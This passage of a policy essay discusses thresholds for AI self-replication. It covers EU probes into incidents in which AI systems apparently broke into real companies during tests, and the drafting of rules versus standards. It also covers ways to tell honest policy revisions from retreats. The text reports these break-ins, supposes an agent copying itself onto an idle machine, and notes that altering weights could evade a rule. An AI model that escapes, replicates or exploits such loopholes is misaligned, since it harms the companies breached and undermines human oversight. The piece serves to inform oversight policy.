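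*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal proceedings could start in December 2026 or January 2027 and lead to fines of up to 3 per cent of yearly sales. The Commission said it was still assessing the companies' replies. Its main legal difficulty is that the AI Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risk, but lawyers have questioned whether the Act applies that broadly.

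The exemption matters for any replication threshold because a system able to replicate will exist inside a company before anyone can buy it. A threshold that applies only at release would not cover the weeks or months when the developer is testing the system, possibly with its safety filters off.

Incidents like these have one clear advantage over tests as evidence that a model has crossed the threshold, in that nobody planted the weaknesses. Critics of Palisade's experiments objected that the targets were insecure by design, and that objection doesn't apply to a break-in at a real company. But these incidents were break-ins, and neither Stanciuc nor Constantin describes a model setting up a copy that made further copies, so they are good evidence about one step of replication but not about the rest.

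Treating every incident as a crossing would also give companies a strong reason not to look for escapes, because reporting one would mean losing a product launch. It would be better to make reporting compulsory and have each serious incident automatically trigger an end-to-end run by outside evaluators. The incident itself would count as a crossing only if it met the written definition.

Companies shouldn't decide alone which incidents are serious. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four further kinds of unwanted behaviour, reported that the cases had had minimal real-world impact, and ranked them well below the summer's break-ins. That ranking seems reasonable, but a system can show an important ability while doing little harm. For example, an agent that only sets up a working copy of itself on an idle machine harms almost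 nobody, even though it has shown nearly all the abilities a replication threshold is meant to detect.

### Precise rules and broad standards

Lawyers have long faced this drafting problem as a choice between rules and standards. A speed limit of 100 kilometres an hour is a rule, while "drive with reasonable care" is a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued that the main difference is when somebody works out the details. Whoever writes a rule does this once, before anyone acts, while a judge applying a standard does it afterwards, case by case. A rule therefore takes more work to write than a standard, but less to apply.

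Suppose that writing a precise replication test costs $5 million and each use of it costs $50,000, whereas a general standard costs $500,000 to write and $350,000 each time experts argue over a model. These figures are only illustrative. The rule is cheaper overall once the number of decisions exceeds

(5,000,000 − 500,000) / (350,000 − 50,000) = 15.

If new models make the test obsolete every year, the rule is worth writing only if somebody will use it more than 15 times a year. A single company may not use it that often, but a regulator that applies one test to the whole industry easily could. This gives companies a reason to share tests even if they keep separate policies.

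Anthropic gave much the same reason for abandoning tests fixed in advance, saying that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them beforehand. But when a driver is held to a standard of reasonable care, a judge decides whether the driver met it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy decide whether the company's own risk assessment is adequate. The company acknowledges that one developer's idea of a good assessment may be very different from another's.

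Rules have the opposite weakness, since people can follow the wording and still defeat the purpose. If a rule counted only copies with identical weights, a developer could avoid it by altering the weights of each copy. Copies could also fall outside the rule without anyone intending it, because researchers may compress a model's weights to make it cheaper to run.

A sensible policy would use both a rule and a standard. It might read: "We will act if a system completes the named test, or if other evidence gives good reason to think it meets the definition. Failing the named test is not enough to clear a system." The rule would prevent the company from explaining away a clear pass, and the standard would cover replicators that the test's designers didn't anticipate.

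### Telling a revision from a retreat

Thresholds sometimes need to be revised. COSPAR has changed its limits for Mars as evidence and expert opinion changed, and the Viking team was right to distrust its own rule once the soil produced unexpected results. Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. The number of versions can't show whether a company is learning or yielding to pressure, but three conditions would help outsiders to tell.

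**The company should publish in advance the reasons that would justify a change.** Anthropic's changelog, which is unusually informative, and the section of its *Risk Report* (2026) on policy changes since the previous report both give reasons alongside a change or after it. SB 53 likewise gives a large developer 30 days after an important change to publish a justification. A reason written afterwards may be honest, but people can nearly always find one. In 2023 Anthropic could have written that it would drop the replication trigger if models passed the tasks but still couldn't keep a copy running for a month. Anyone could then have checked whether that had happened.

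**Evaluators should run the old and new tests side by side.** Suppose a developer puts ten recent models through both, and the old threshold catches six while the new one catches only two of those six. The new threshold is looser, however the developer describes it. That may be an improvement if the other four models were false alarms, but the developer should then explain why each one was. A model already in testing should be judged by the old threshold as well as the new one. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising its framework just as a coming model, Astra, neared the "critical" level for cybersecurity, which is a suspicious time to change the rules. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra was nearing that level. On 1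 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed the model at that level under the existing framework and said that this required stronger safeguards, so OpenAI did not use the new framework to avoid that finding.

**Someone who doesn't profit from the release should decide.** At Anthropic, the chief executive and the responsible official propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the company's public mission. The trust doesn't have to consent to these changes, but it does have to consent to any risk report that relies heavily on the argument that competitors are just as dangerous. Anthropic has therefore already accepted an outside veto on one kind of decision and could extend it to policy changes. Each year a third party checks whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether the results were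 good.

OpenAI has gone further in giving outsiders access. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes bringing in Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce to evaluate the company's models and safeguards from inside, with rules on conflicts of interest and publication. Assessors like these could run the old and new tests side by side. But their findings would bind the company only if they, or a regulator who reads their reports, had the power to refuse a change.
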